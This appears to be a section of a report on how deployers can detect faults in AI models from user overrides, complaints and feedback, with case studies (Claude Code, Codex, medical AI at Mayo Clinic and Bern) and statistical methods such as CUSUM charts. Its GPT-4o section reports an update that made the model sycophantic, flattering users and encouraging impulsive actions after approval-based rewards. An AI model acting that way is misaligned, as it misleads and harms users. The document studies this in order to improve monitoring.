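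The dates support him on this point. File reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, before Anthropic hid any reasoning and before the first of the three faults in the postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms in the analysis closely match those faults. However, the logs include only the first week of the second fault and end two weeks before the third began.

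A different change may explain the February decline. Cherny wrote that on 9 February Claude Code had begun to let the model decide how long to reason. He later read five sessions submitted by a user who had complained, all run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts such as a version number, and Cherny suspected that the February change was the cause. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list that change as a fault, so users may have correctly noticed a problem that it doesn't cover.

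Many users had another theory, that Anthropic had weakened Claude because it was short of computing power. Anthropic told Axios that the lower effort setting had nothing to do with a shortage (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). Outsiders can't verify its motives. Users could see what Claude did but not most of the servers, prompts and settings behind it, so their reports were better evidence of a change than of its cause. A deployer that disproves the users' explanation still has to look for what caused the change they reported.

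### The GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on stored test material, generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test to compare a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one, and those users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who tested the model before launch said it "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage and decided to launch.

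Users' approval contributed to the fault. In this kind of training, a model learns to produce answers that receive a higher reward. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

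OpenAI then used the same kind of feedback to judge the result in the A/B test. Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 70% of rated answers from the old version and 74% from the new one. The answers could have become more helpful or more flattering. A metric based on approval can't separate the two, and it may improve as the flattery gets worse.

The testers' vague doubts were a better warning than the approval of a larger group. They were experienced staff who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, so the case doesn't show that ordinary frontline users would have noticed. It also doesn't show how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and if some testers had found each one slightly off, their doubts about this update would have meant little.

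OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The company monitored user feedback, usage and internal signals over the weekend but doesn't say which revealed the problem. It has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good.

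### Complaints without a confirmed fault

These three cases can't show how often complaints are right, because companies tend to write postmortems when they have found a fault. If there were 20 waves of complaints in a year and companies wrote about only the six that had a real fault behind them, someone who read only postmortems would think that complaints are always justified, when the true share is 30%. A deployer needs that share to decide how seriously to take the next wave. Postmortems also leave out faults that nobody noticed.

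Willison wrote in a 2025 post that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. He gave no count, and few companies publish investigations that find nothing. OpenAI came closest to doing so with Codex, its coding tool. Complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it. Staff saw no immediate sign of a problem in their own use or in the main product metrics, but the company assigned a team of engineers to investigate full time.

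*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small problems but no large fault that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation became too long, Codex summarised it and started again from the summary. Repeated summaries made Codex less accurate, and a growing share of sessions used them.

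Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools over time, and OpenAI's evaluations suggested that it worked best with a simple setup, so some people may have had worse results because they were asking more of the product. Others complained that Codex had become slower. Its response times had improved overall, but the complaint had some basis because in a few sessions Codex kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits.

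The investigation also missed a bug. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) traced it to a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025, which removed settings that tell other software where to find its libraries. This made one numerical test run about 11 times slower. The bug affected only users with certain setups and began after complaints had started to rise, so it can't explain all the complaints. The programmer reported it on 8 January 2026, more than three months after that version's release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

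Engineers who search a complex product for bugs will usually find some, so finding a bug after a wave of complaints is weak evidence that the complaints were about that bug. The evidence is much stronger if complaints increase when the bug gets worse, as happened at Anthropic on 29 August 2025, or if users describe a distinctive symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

### Other cases in 2026

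In January 2026, an outside tracker was apparently testing Claude Code once a day on 50 programming tasks. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, confirmed a fault that began on 26 January and said Anthropic had reversed it two days later. A SWE-bench co-author, whose benchmark is a standard set of programming tasks, said in the same discussion that the test was too small and recommended 300 tasks with five or ten runs a day. If a model solves half of 50 tasks, chance can move its daily score by about 14 percentage points either way, so the tracker could easily have shown a decline in a week when nothing was wrong.

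There is less evidence of a fault in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how users went from praising the model to complaining about it within days of its September launch. Users suspected that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Some said an update on 15 September had helped. The report includes no confirmation of the cause from OpenAI.

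Complaints are also so common that their existence alone is weak evidence of a failure. In one week of August 2026, the anonymous blog The AI Downside collected complaints from Reddit that Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude were all doing less than before (*‘Gotten Lazy’*, 2026). Several were about usage limits, prices or the loss of a favourite model, which can make a product worse for users without any fault in its answers.

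Users can also fail to notice a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately passed some requests for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. A drop in quality is even harder to notice when nobody is watching. InfoQ quotes a Claude Code user who warned that in automated workflows, it can stay hidden until several tasks later.

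Outside monitors can provide a limited check on claims of decline. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* (2026) tracks 25 models with 75 detectors, which work much like CUSUM charts and respond only to a sustained fall in test scores. As of 8 November 2026, none of the detectors had signalled a decline. But if the tracker tests models directly, rather than through products such as Claude Code, it would have missed all three faults of that spring, because none of them affected use of the models through Anthropic's API.

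## How deployers can collect overrides, comments and complaints

Few users can back up a complaint with thousands of session files, as one programmer using Claude Code did. A deployer can make ordinary complaints almost as useful by recording every output and attaching users' reactions to it.

### A record for each output

In *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Noori, Boussina and colleagues propose a standard record called MedLog, which they tried out in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. The software opens a record when a model starts to run, so a record exists even if the model fails. It adds feedback and outcomes later. To interpret users' reactions, a deployer needs these items in particular:

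| Item | What it makes possible | What the deployer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Comparing overrides before and after an update | A bad update looks like a change in users |
| Input reference | Looking up the data the model received | Engineers can't reproduce an error or trace a broken data feed |
| Output | Checking what the user saw | Nobody can judge whether a complaint was right |
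| User's action | Counting overrides | Only written complaints remain |
| Reason | Separating model errors from other causes | Every override looks like a model error |
| Time taken | Finding outputs that users accepted too fast to have read | Careful agreement looks the same as an unread click |
| User role | Finding outputs that reach the wrong staff | A problem for nurses disappears in an average with doctors |
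| Later outcome | Checking whether the user or the model was right | Disagreements stay unresolved |

The version should cover the software around the model, since all three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were in that software. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running medical imaging models at six Canadian sites. The team found that the same model could give different results with different versions of PyTorch, a common machine learning library. They now ship each model with ten benchmark exams so that a hospital can confirm its copy reproduces the original predictions.

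Deployers can use a log to confirm a complaint and measure the problem. In an intensive care unit in Bern, clinicians said that BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, often raised alarms just after patients arrived. MedLog records from 212 admissions showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors.

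The same records revealed a fault that clinicians couldn't see. BEACON uses lactate, a blood measurement that rises when circulation fails. As the time since the last lactate test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. A doctor could easily have mistaken the falling score for improvement. BEACON's developers had looked for an effect like this before deployment, but their test left out the periods with missing measurements, where the effect was strongest.

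Knowing the reasons and outcomes can also change how an analyst interprets an ignored alert. In Ho Chi Minh City, MedLog recorded the use of a model that predicts whether tetanus will get worse. Clinicians were more likely to ignore its alerts for the most severely ill patients, even though they more often judged those alerts to reflect real illness. They may already have known how ill the patients were. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came within six hours of a deterioration. Without the outcome, an analyst might have counted these as false alarms.

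Full records take up space and contain private information. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to patient data instead of copies, and keeping detailed traces only for a sample of cases or after a major update.

### Comparing the channels

Users' reactions can reach a deployer in several ways:

| Channel | Effort for the user | Volume | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, rework and reject buttons | One click | High if the click is part of the job | Whether the user disagreed, but not why |
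| Reason menu | One or two more clicks | Up to one per override | Easy to count, but limited to the listed reasons |
| Free text | A few words | Low to moderate | Sometimes names the fault |
| Ticket | Several minutes | Low | Describes one problem and allows follow-up |
| Short survey | A few minutes, occasionally | Depends on who replies | Includes people who rarely complain |
| Interview | Half an hour or more | Very low | Can explain how the tool fits into the work |

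Users give no feedback on most outputs, even when giving it is easy. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 638 of the reports that PACS-AI returned over 13 weeks, or 14.9%. Of these ratings, 498 were positive and 140 were negative. A negative rating opened a short list of reasons. The most common was a missed finding (41), followed by disagreement with a measurement (33), unclear or wordy text (24), the wrong images or side of the body (19) and slowness (14). The other nine had various reasons. A slow report and a missed finding need different repairs, so even a short list can save engineers time.

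Deployers can collect feedback through a short menu with an optional comment box. Kadoury and colleagues argue that free text can't guide recalibration and that feedback needs fixed fields, which the menu provides. The comment box captures problems the menu's designer didn't think of. In the clinical feedback programme described by Rubins and colleagues, for example, a single comment helped to reveal that a list of beta blockers left out carvedilol, a problem no menu would have listed.

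Making the box compulsory often produces meaningless answers, as the strings of "CCCC" at the two Saudi hospitals suggest. A doctor who wants to place an order can get past the box by typing any character, while an honest answer takes longer and brings no benefit if nobody reads it. The true reason may also be missing from the menu, in which case the doctor picks the closest or first option. A deployer will probably get better answers by requiring reasons only for the riskiest overrides and including "this alert is wrong" as an option.

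Users also have little reason to keep reporting faults if nobody answers. A nurse who reports a wrong alert and sees it again the next week will probably conclude that reporting is a waste of time. If users then stop reporting, the log looks the same as it would if the fault had gone away.

### The Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed itself. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline or measure organs, while others process images. The clinic began releasing them in 2019 but only started systematic monitoring in spring 2024.

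For four algorithms, radiologists click "accept" to send the result to the image archive, "rework" to send it to specialists for correction, or "reject", mostly when the image is too noisy to measure. A rise in rejections could therefore come from worse images rather than a worse model. For another four, imaging specialists check and correct the outlines before a doctor uses them. Staff also review results from the other nine, but the software doesn't record their reactions.

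Anyone who finds an error can submit a ticket. Software sorts the tickets by severity, and technical staff compare what the user saw with what should have happened. They tell the user when they have fixed the problem.

The team also receives a weekly email with the number of times each algorithm ran, and plots the counts on control charts with limits based on earlier years. Two algorithms' counts fell to zero. The first, which maps nerve fibres in brain scans, stopped running because somebody had changed the description attached to the scans and the routing software no longer recognised them. Support staff ran it on request until the team updated the routing rules. The second, which outlines organs for prostate radiotherapy, stopped receiving images because of a change in the clinic's technical systems. The team learned that another model could do the job and retired the old one.

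Before 2024, the team often learned about missing results from radiologists, whose own reports had to wait in the meantime. Weekly counts work well for these two algorithms because they normally run about 30 times a week, so a week with no runs would almost never happen by chance. An algorithm that averages three runs a week would have an empty week by chance two or three times a year.

Tickets were less useful when a problem had a hidden pattern. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed to produce a result, so specialists had to draw the outline from scratch. This raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists noticed the problem first and reported many of the failures, but each case looked different. During the 2024 annual review, the team compared the settings of failed and successful scans and found that many of the failures came from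 a new type of CT scanner. The cause was the very large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce.

The buttons also produced a false alarm. Radiologists' clicks on results from a body composition algorithm suddenly rose far above the usual level because one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm, had been clicking on both sets. The team explained the buttons to the user and improved its training materials.

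In response to annual requests for feedback, users of an algorithm that aligns PET scans with CT or MR scans called it a huge timesaver but complained that it didn't support enough radiotracers, the substances that make tissue visible on a PET scan. Cook and colleagues write that they wouldn't have known what to improve without this feedback. The problem would not have appeared in an error log, because the algorithm wasn't malfunctioning.

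### Feedback at two health systems

Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt collected comments on rule-based alerts through the override comment box and a row of three faces that opened a separate feedback page. Rubins and colleagues report a 30-month collection period, but the dates they give, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41 months.

| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 21.3 million | 26.1 million |
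| Override comments | 393,444 | 229,826 |
| Comments through the faces | 2,033 | 606 |

The two systems received 623,270 override comments but 2,639 comments through the faces. The override box was already part of clinicians' work. At Mass General Brigham, 35,832 people used it, compared with 1,128 who commented through the faces. But many override comments were ordinary clinical notes, while a larger share of the comments through the faces pointed to something the team could change.

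About two-thirds of the clicks on face icons at Mass General Brigham came without a comment. The team didn't investigate those, because it couldn't tell from a frown alone whether the alert was faulty or the user was annoyed with the software in general.

Comments left through the faces came with the user's name and a reference to the patient's visit. Staff checked the patient's chart where necessary, tested the alert's logic, and tried to share their findings with each person who had used the faces. Users were often grateful and sometimes mentioned other problems with the software. The study didn't test whether replies led to more feedback.

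In three of its four case studies, the team corrected one alert's logic, added carvedilol to another's drug list and gave the sepsis alerts an explanation. In the fourth, an alert prompted doctors to restore a patient's "primary team" if somebody had removed it. A user at a small community hospital complained that the alert wasn't helpful. The team called the user and learned that the hospital never assigned primary teams, so the alert was firing for every patient there. The team switched it off at that hospital.

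Some clinicians used the override box to send messages. On an alert about metal implants and MRI scans, they typed notes such as "please discuss with patient", apparently expecting the MRI staff to read them, but the staff never received the notes. Deployers should therefore label comment boxes with who will read the comments and when.

The Mass General Brigham team spent about an hour each working day reading override comments, with up to another half hour for closer review. That works out at six to eight seconds per comment, which is possible only because most are short. The team included two doctors, four senior software staff and two data scientists. A small hospital might struggle to do the same, but it could start with the alerts that fire most often.

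### Measuring the users

To interpret an override rate, a deployer needs to know how often users override wrong outputs (*h*) and right ones (*f*). Reviewing only the rejected outputs shows how many overrides were justified, but not how many errors users missed.

Suppose users override 2,400 of 10,000 outputs and accept 7,600. Experts review a random 200 from each group without knowing which group an output came from. They find that 25% of the overridden outputs and 5.3% of the accepted ones were wrong. Across all 10,000 outputs, these rates imply that users caught about 600 wrong outputs and missed about 400, so *h* is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Users also overrode 1,800 of the 9,000 correct outputs, so *f* is 20%.

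The estimate of *h* is rough because it depends on only ten or eleven errors in the accepted sample. Allowing for chance, *h* could be from about 45% to 80%. Reviewing more accepted outputs would narrow the range considerably.

Ratings that users volunteer can't replace a random sample. Kadoury and colleagues note that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the clinicians' agreement rate is a biased estimate of accuracy. In Montreal, 22% of ratings were negative. The true share of unsatisfactory reports could have been as low as about 3% if clinicians would have approved every report they didn't rate, or much higher than 22% if they skipped many bad ones.

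### Tests with known wrong outputs

A deployer can also measure *h* directly by giving users outputs it knows are wrong. Similarly, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them.

The test has to resemble normal work, with far fewer errors than the 30% in the mammography experiment, so it needs many cases. Measuring an *h* of about 60% to within 10 points takes around 90 wrong outputs. If one output in 50 is wrong, users have to judge about 4,500 outputs, or 90 each in a group of 50.

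In live care, a false result could lead to a needless scan, a wrong drug or a missed diagnosis. Even if somebody corrects it within minutes, a doctor may have spent those minutes on the wrong patient. Testing users on old cases in a training session is much safer, and a hospital can use errors its model has made. However, users may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

If a hospital wants to test staff during real work, it should use only outputs that can't affect treatment before someone reveals the test, and an ethics committee should review the plan. Staff should know that tests take place, though not when. The tests also affect patients, because a doctor who spends time on a fake case has less time for them. For models that give urgent warnings, these conditions may be impossible to meet, in which case the hospital will have to review past outputs instead.

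### What keeps users silent

Lack of time is the simplest barrier to reporting. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of checking them. A radiologist who has to finish a certain number of scans per hour loses time by pressing "rework", and more by writing a ticket. Counting that time as part of the job would reduce the penalty.

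Requiring a supervisor's approval to override an alert also hides disagreement, as it did when the nurse Melissa Beebe followed a sepsis alert she thought was wrong. Some approval rules exist for good reason, since an unjustified override can hurt a patient. A hospital could keep such a rule and add a button that lets nurses record their disagreement while following the alert.

Override rates become less informative when managers use them to judge staff. If a high rate counts against nurses, they may accept more wrong alerts, as moderators may when they are scored on how often they agree with a classifier. If managers treat a low rate as a sign of carelessness, nurses may override a few correct alerts to look attentive. A deployer can reduce this pressure by giving managers only group totals and promising in writing not to use individual records in appraisals.

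Fear of reprisal is harder to remove because the most useful feedback usually identifies who gave it. Rubins and colleagues often contacted users to find out what had happened, which they could not have done with anonymous comments. Noori and colleagues also recommend recording the individual clinician's identity where possible and limiting who can see the log. Some people will still hesitate to criticise a tool their employer has just bought.

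Aviation has a way to follow up on reports while protecting the people who file them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report before they remove the name and other identifying details and add the report to the database. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports, so pilots can see that someone reads what they submit.

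Pilots who report an accidental violation to NASA within ten days also generally avoid an FAA penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A hospital could copy most of this scheme by having a patient safety team, not line managers, receive reports about AI. But protection from punishment would matter less to someone whose only complaint is that a model is wrong. The scheme also can't measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

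### Legal duties

Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, to keep logs for at least six months. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it. The deployer must also inform the provider (usually the company that developed the system) or distributor, and the national authority that supervises such products. After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider first. If it can't reach the provider, it must report directly to the authority, according to VDE, a German engineering association.

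Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act mainly concern providers. Article 72 requires them to monitor how their high-risk systems perform in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. In September 2025, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance on incident reports.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the dates. Article 26 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in employment and credit assessment. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so these two articles probably have little practical effect until the later dates. The Commission must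 publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the rules cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The duty to keep logs covers those that a system generates automatically, and these may not include a user's reason for an override. A draft European standard lists events that deployers should be able to monitor, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither that standard nor a related international one was final.

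In the United States, hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, and must tell the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so a model could give wrong answers for months without a hospital having to report it. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that encouraged manufacturers of AI devices to plan how to monitor performance after release. In September 2025, it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of these devices in real use, including how people interact with them. Neither document requires hospitals to record overrides or complaints.

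## How to weight the signals and decide when to investigate

A deployer that logs overrides and complaints will record some every day, mostly while the model is working properly. To decide when to investigate, the deployer can measure how often users normally override the model and watch for shifts in that rate that aren't explained by changes in the cases. It can then consider any such shift alongside other evidence and investigate in proportion to the harm a fault could do.

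### Baselines and case mix

Some users override far more than others, and some tasks give them more reason to. If a hospital tracks one override rate for all staff, a change in the rota can look like a fault in the model. Separate baselines for each user and task avoid this, but many users will have seen too few outputs to have a reliable rate of their own. A nurse who has overridden 5 of her first 10 alerts, for example, may not normally override half of them. The hospital can blend her record with her group's. If the group overrides 20% of alerts and the hospital gives that rate the weight of 40 alerts, it adds 8 overrides to her 5, and her baseline is (5 + 8) / (10 + 40), or 26%. The baseline will move towards her own rate as she sees more alerts.

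The baseline should come from weeks in which an audit found few errors, so that it doesn't include a fault.

A change in the mix of cases can also look like a model fault. Suppose users override 10% of outputs on simple cases and 50% on complex ones. If complex cases rise from 35% to 50% of the total, the override rate rises from 24% to 30%, even though neither the model nor the users have changed.

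Hospitals face the same difficulty when they compare surgeons, because a surgeon who takes on frail patients will have more complications. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, studied 10,974 operations by 45 surgeons in Lyon. They built a model of each patient's risk from a separate set of operations by the same surgeons, using factors such as age, other illnesses and the urgency of the operation. They then compared each patient's outcome with the model's prediction. A deployer can do the same with overrides by predicting the chance of an override from the task, the user's role and the patient's condition.

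The deployer can more safely adjust for facts recorded outside the model, such as the patient's age or the type of referral, than for the model's own scores. In Allegheny County, the fault made many risk scores too low, so an analyst who treated a low score as a sign of a simple case would have been adjusting for the fault itself.

### The CUSUM rule

A CUSUM chart, introduced earlier as a running total of evidence, needs two rates: the normal override rate *θ*₀ and a higher rate *θ*₁ that the deployer wants to detect. Each output adds a score *w* to the total:

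- if the user overrides it, *w* = log(*θ*₁ / *θ*₀)
- if the user accepts it, *w* = log((1 − *θ*₁) / (1 − *θ*₀))

The new total is

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *w*)

and the chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *c*. The logarithms are natural ones.

With a normal override rate of 24% and a raised rate of 30%, each override adds 0.223 to the total and each acceptance subtracts 0.082. In 100 normal outputs, 24 overrides add about 5.4 and 76 acceptances subtract about 6.3, so the total tends to fall back to zero. Once the override rate reaches 30%, the total rises by about 0.9 for every 100 outputs. The total can't go below zero, so a long good period doesn't offset the overrides caused by a later fault.

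Adjusting for case mix changes how much each case moves the total. Cordier and colleagues describe a version in which every case has its own expected rate. If a deployer looks for the same rise in the odds of an override, an override that had a 5% chance adds 0.29 to the total, while one that had an 80% chance adds 0.05.

The threshold determines how often the chart raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real change. If *d*₀ is the average fall per output at the normal rate and *d*₁ is the average rise at the raised rate, then approximately:

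- outputs between false alarms = (e^*c* − *c* − 1) / *d*₀
- outputs needed to detect the change = (*c* + e^−*c* − 1) / *d*₁

Here *d*₀ is 0.00895 and *d*₁ is 0.00938. With a threshold of 6, the chart gives a false alarm about every 44,300 outputs and detects the change after about 530. At 200 outputs a day, that means a false alarm about every 220 days and detection after roughly 3 days.

These formulas assume that the total stops exactly at the threshold, but it usually jumps slightly past it. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) gives a formula by David Siegmund that corrects for the jump but assumes normally distributed data. That formula gives about 240 days between false alarms and a delay of 2.6 days, so the simpler figures are good enough for planning.

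Raising the threshold delays detection only slightly. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain that the shortest possible delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. In this example, raising the threshold from 6 to 7 lengthens that interval from 220 days to about 610 and adds only half a day to the delay. This is useful for a deployer with many models, since a hospital with 100 such charts and a threshold of 6 would get a false alarm about every two days.

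No single threshold suits every deployer. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests a way to audit clinical risk models for fairness, ran a CUSUM chart on 48 simulated data streams built from three random starting points. At one threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one starting point, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold and advises deployers to decide in advance how many false alarms they will accept and to calibrate the threshold on their own fault-free data.

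### Overrides compared with a labelled audit

Whether users' overrides would detect a fault better than a formal audit depends on the fault. In the earlier example, users override 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, so if the model's error rate rises from 10% to 25%, the override rate rises from 24% to 30%. An audit would check the error rate itself.

Suppose the deployer audits 50 random cases a week and plots the results on a CUSUM chart. Each error adds 0.916 to the total and each correct output subtracts 0.182. A threshold of about 4.8 gives the same interval between false alarms as the override chart. The audit then needs about 41 cases to detect the fault, which takes about 6 days, plus the time it takes to learn the correct answers.

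| | Overrides | Audit with immediate labels | Audit with labels after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 200 | About 7 | About 7 |
| Days between false alarms | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Average days to detect the fault | 3 | 6 | 36 |

Analysing overrides reveals the fault 33 days sooner than the slower audit does, and label delay accounts for 30 of those days. The other three arise because there are far more accept-or-override decisions than audited cases, which outweighs the fact that each audited case contains about ten times as much evidence about this fault. With immediate labels, an audit of about 140 cases a week would reveal the fault as quickly as the overrides. A deployer whose experts can label outputs on the same day might therefore do better to pay for a larger audit than to analyse overrides.

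*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the effect of label delay in a simulated decline in a model's performance. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and monitors without labels gave no reliable warning. A detector with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, the alarm came several steps later, and with labels a month late, it never came. However, the month's delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so the last result is little evidence of whether the detector would eventually have raised an alarm.

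Sometimes a deployer can shorten the delay by counting bad outcomes as soon as they occur. *CGR-CUSUM* compares charts for monitoring failures of medical implants. One chart recorded whether each implant had failed within a year, so it had to wait a year for every patient. Charts that counted each failure when it happened signalled about a year earlier, but they missed two hospitals that the slower chart flagged. Solozobov suggests a similar method for card fraud that uses early customer reports to estimate the final total. The estimate will be wrong if customers start reporting fraud faster or more slowly.

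Overrides can also take much longer to reveal a failure than in this example. In Allegheny County, workers overrode wrong flags only about 9 percentage points more often than correct ones, and there were about 75 flags a month. If the share of wrong flags had risen from 5% to 25%, a chart with a false alarm every 220 days would have taken about four months to detect the rise.

### When users influence one another

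The CUSUM formulas assume that each user's decision is independent of the others. In practice, a shift leader may tell a whole team to ignore the model, or one bad case may make everybody suspicious for a week. Overrides then arrive in clusters, which can push the total over the threshold by chance.

Suppose users influence one another so much that 200 decisions contain only as much information as 50 independent ones. In a rough calculation that treats this as four times the usual variation, a threshold of 6 would give a false alarm every four or five days instead of every 220 days. Restoring the original interval would require a threshold of about 19, which would increase the detection delay from 3 days to about 8. Detection would then be slower than with the audit that has immediate labels, but still much faster than with the audit whose labels arrive after 30 days.

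A deployer can check how often the chart raises false alarms by running it on data from a past year when the model was sound. If it would have raised an alarm every week, the threshold is too low for that group of users. Counting at most one override per user or team per day also reduces the effect of clusters, but it discards some useful information.

### Weighing reports with Bayes' rule

Written complaints are usually too rare to track on a chart, but a deployer can weigh them with Bayes' rule. The deployer starts with the odds that the model has a fault and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each report. The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving that report if the model has a fault, divided by the chance of receiving it if the model doesn't.

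If 2% of weeks have a fault, the starting odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Three independent reports, each three times as likely in a week with a fault as in a week without one, multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The new odds are 0.55, a probability of about 36%.

If all three people are repeating one forum post, the deployer has only one piece of evidence and should multiply the odds by 3 once, which gives a probability of about 6%. If two people are repeating the post and the third noticed the problem independently, the probability is about 16%. The easiest way to tell is to ask each person for an example from their own work. Someone who read the post but can also show a faulty output from their own work has added evidence.

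The 36% also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is often a guess because few deployers have enough confirmed faults to estimate it. If each report were only twice as likely when there is a fault as when there isn't, the probability would be 14%. If each were five times as likely, it would be 72%. A report of a distinctive symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer, should get a much higher ratio.

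The estimate should also account for the users who didn't complain. Suppose 40 people use the model, and each has a 5% chance of complaining in a sound week and a 15% chance in a faulty one. The deployer should expect two complaints in a sound week and six in a faulty one, so three complaints are slightly reassuring. Together with the silence of the other 37 users, they lower the probability of a fault from 2% to about 0.9%. The 36% figure applies only when that silence is weak evidence, for example because the other users hadn't used the affected feature.

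### Combining users' reports with other data

Likelihood ratios from different sources can be multiplied if the sources are independent, as an unusual change in the inputs and a rise in overrides may be. Overrides and complaints from the same annoyed users are not independent, so multiplying their ratios would count the same annoyance twice.

Solozobov proposes a simpler score that weights each source by how well it covers a type of fault: 1 for strong coverage, 0.5 for moderate and 0.25 for weak. Solozobov calls these weights heuristic, and a deployer would need its own data to set them properly.

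Staff knowledge can help explain a change in a model's inputs. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that predicts which customers will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers become younger, but the predictions may still be sound. If a competitor advertises to the same people, some of the shop's customers may leave for reasons absent from the model's training data. A monitor that only detects changed inputs doesn't show which change is harmful.

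Leest and colleagues suggest asking marketing staff and other experts to describe in advance which events could change the data, and how. When the inputs change, software calculates a Bayes factor for each event, which measures how much better that event explains the recent data than the original training data does. An engineer then sees the most likely explanations. In simulations, the method was less accurate when experts were overconfident in wrong estimates. The researchers had not yet tested it with practitioners.

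### Estimating a reporter's reliability

A deployer with hundreds of reports may want to start with those from people whose past reports were right more often. It could score each person by the share of their past reports that an investigation confirmed, but this is unfair to people with short records. A newcomer whose only report was mistaken would score zero.

Blending each user's record with the group average also helps here. If 30% of the group's reports are usually right and the deployer gives that average the weight of ten reports, a newcomer whose only report was unconfirmed would score 3 out of 11, or 27%. An experienced user with 25 confirmed reports out of 50 would score 28 out of 60, or 47%. The deployer would look at the experienced user's reports first but would still consider the newcomer's.

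The ranking can also be self-fulfilling, because users whose reports rank too low to be investigated have no way to improve their scores. The deployer should therefore investigate a random share of low-ranked reports, perhaps one in ten.

Agreement with colleagues is a particularly bad measure of a user's reliability. Suppose a speech recognition model fails for patients with one regional accent, and two nurses in a team of 50 see nearly all of those patients. The two will complain about a model that the other 48 find excellent. If the deployer discounts unusual opinions, it will ignore the people best placed to notice the fault. It should instead compare the two nurses' reports with the experience of others who treat the same patients, or check the recordings.

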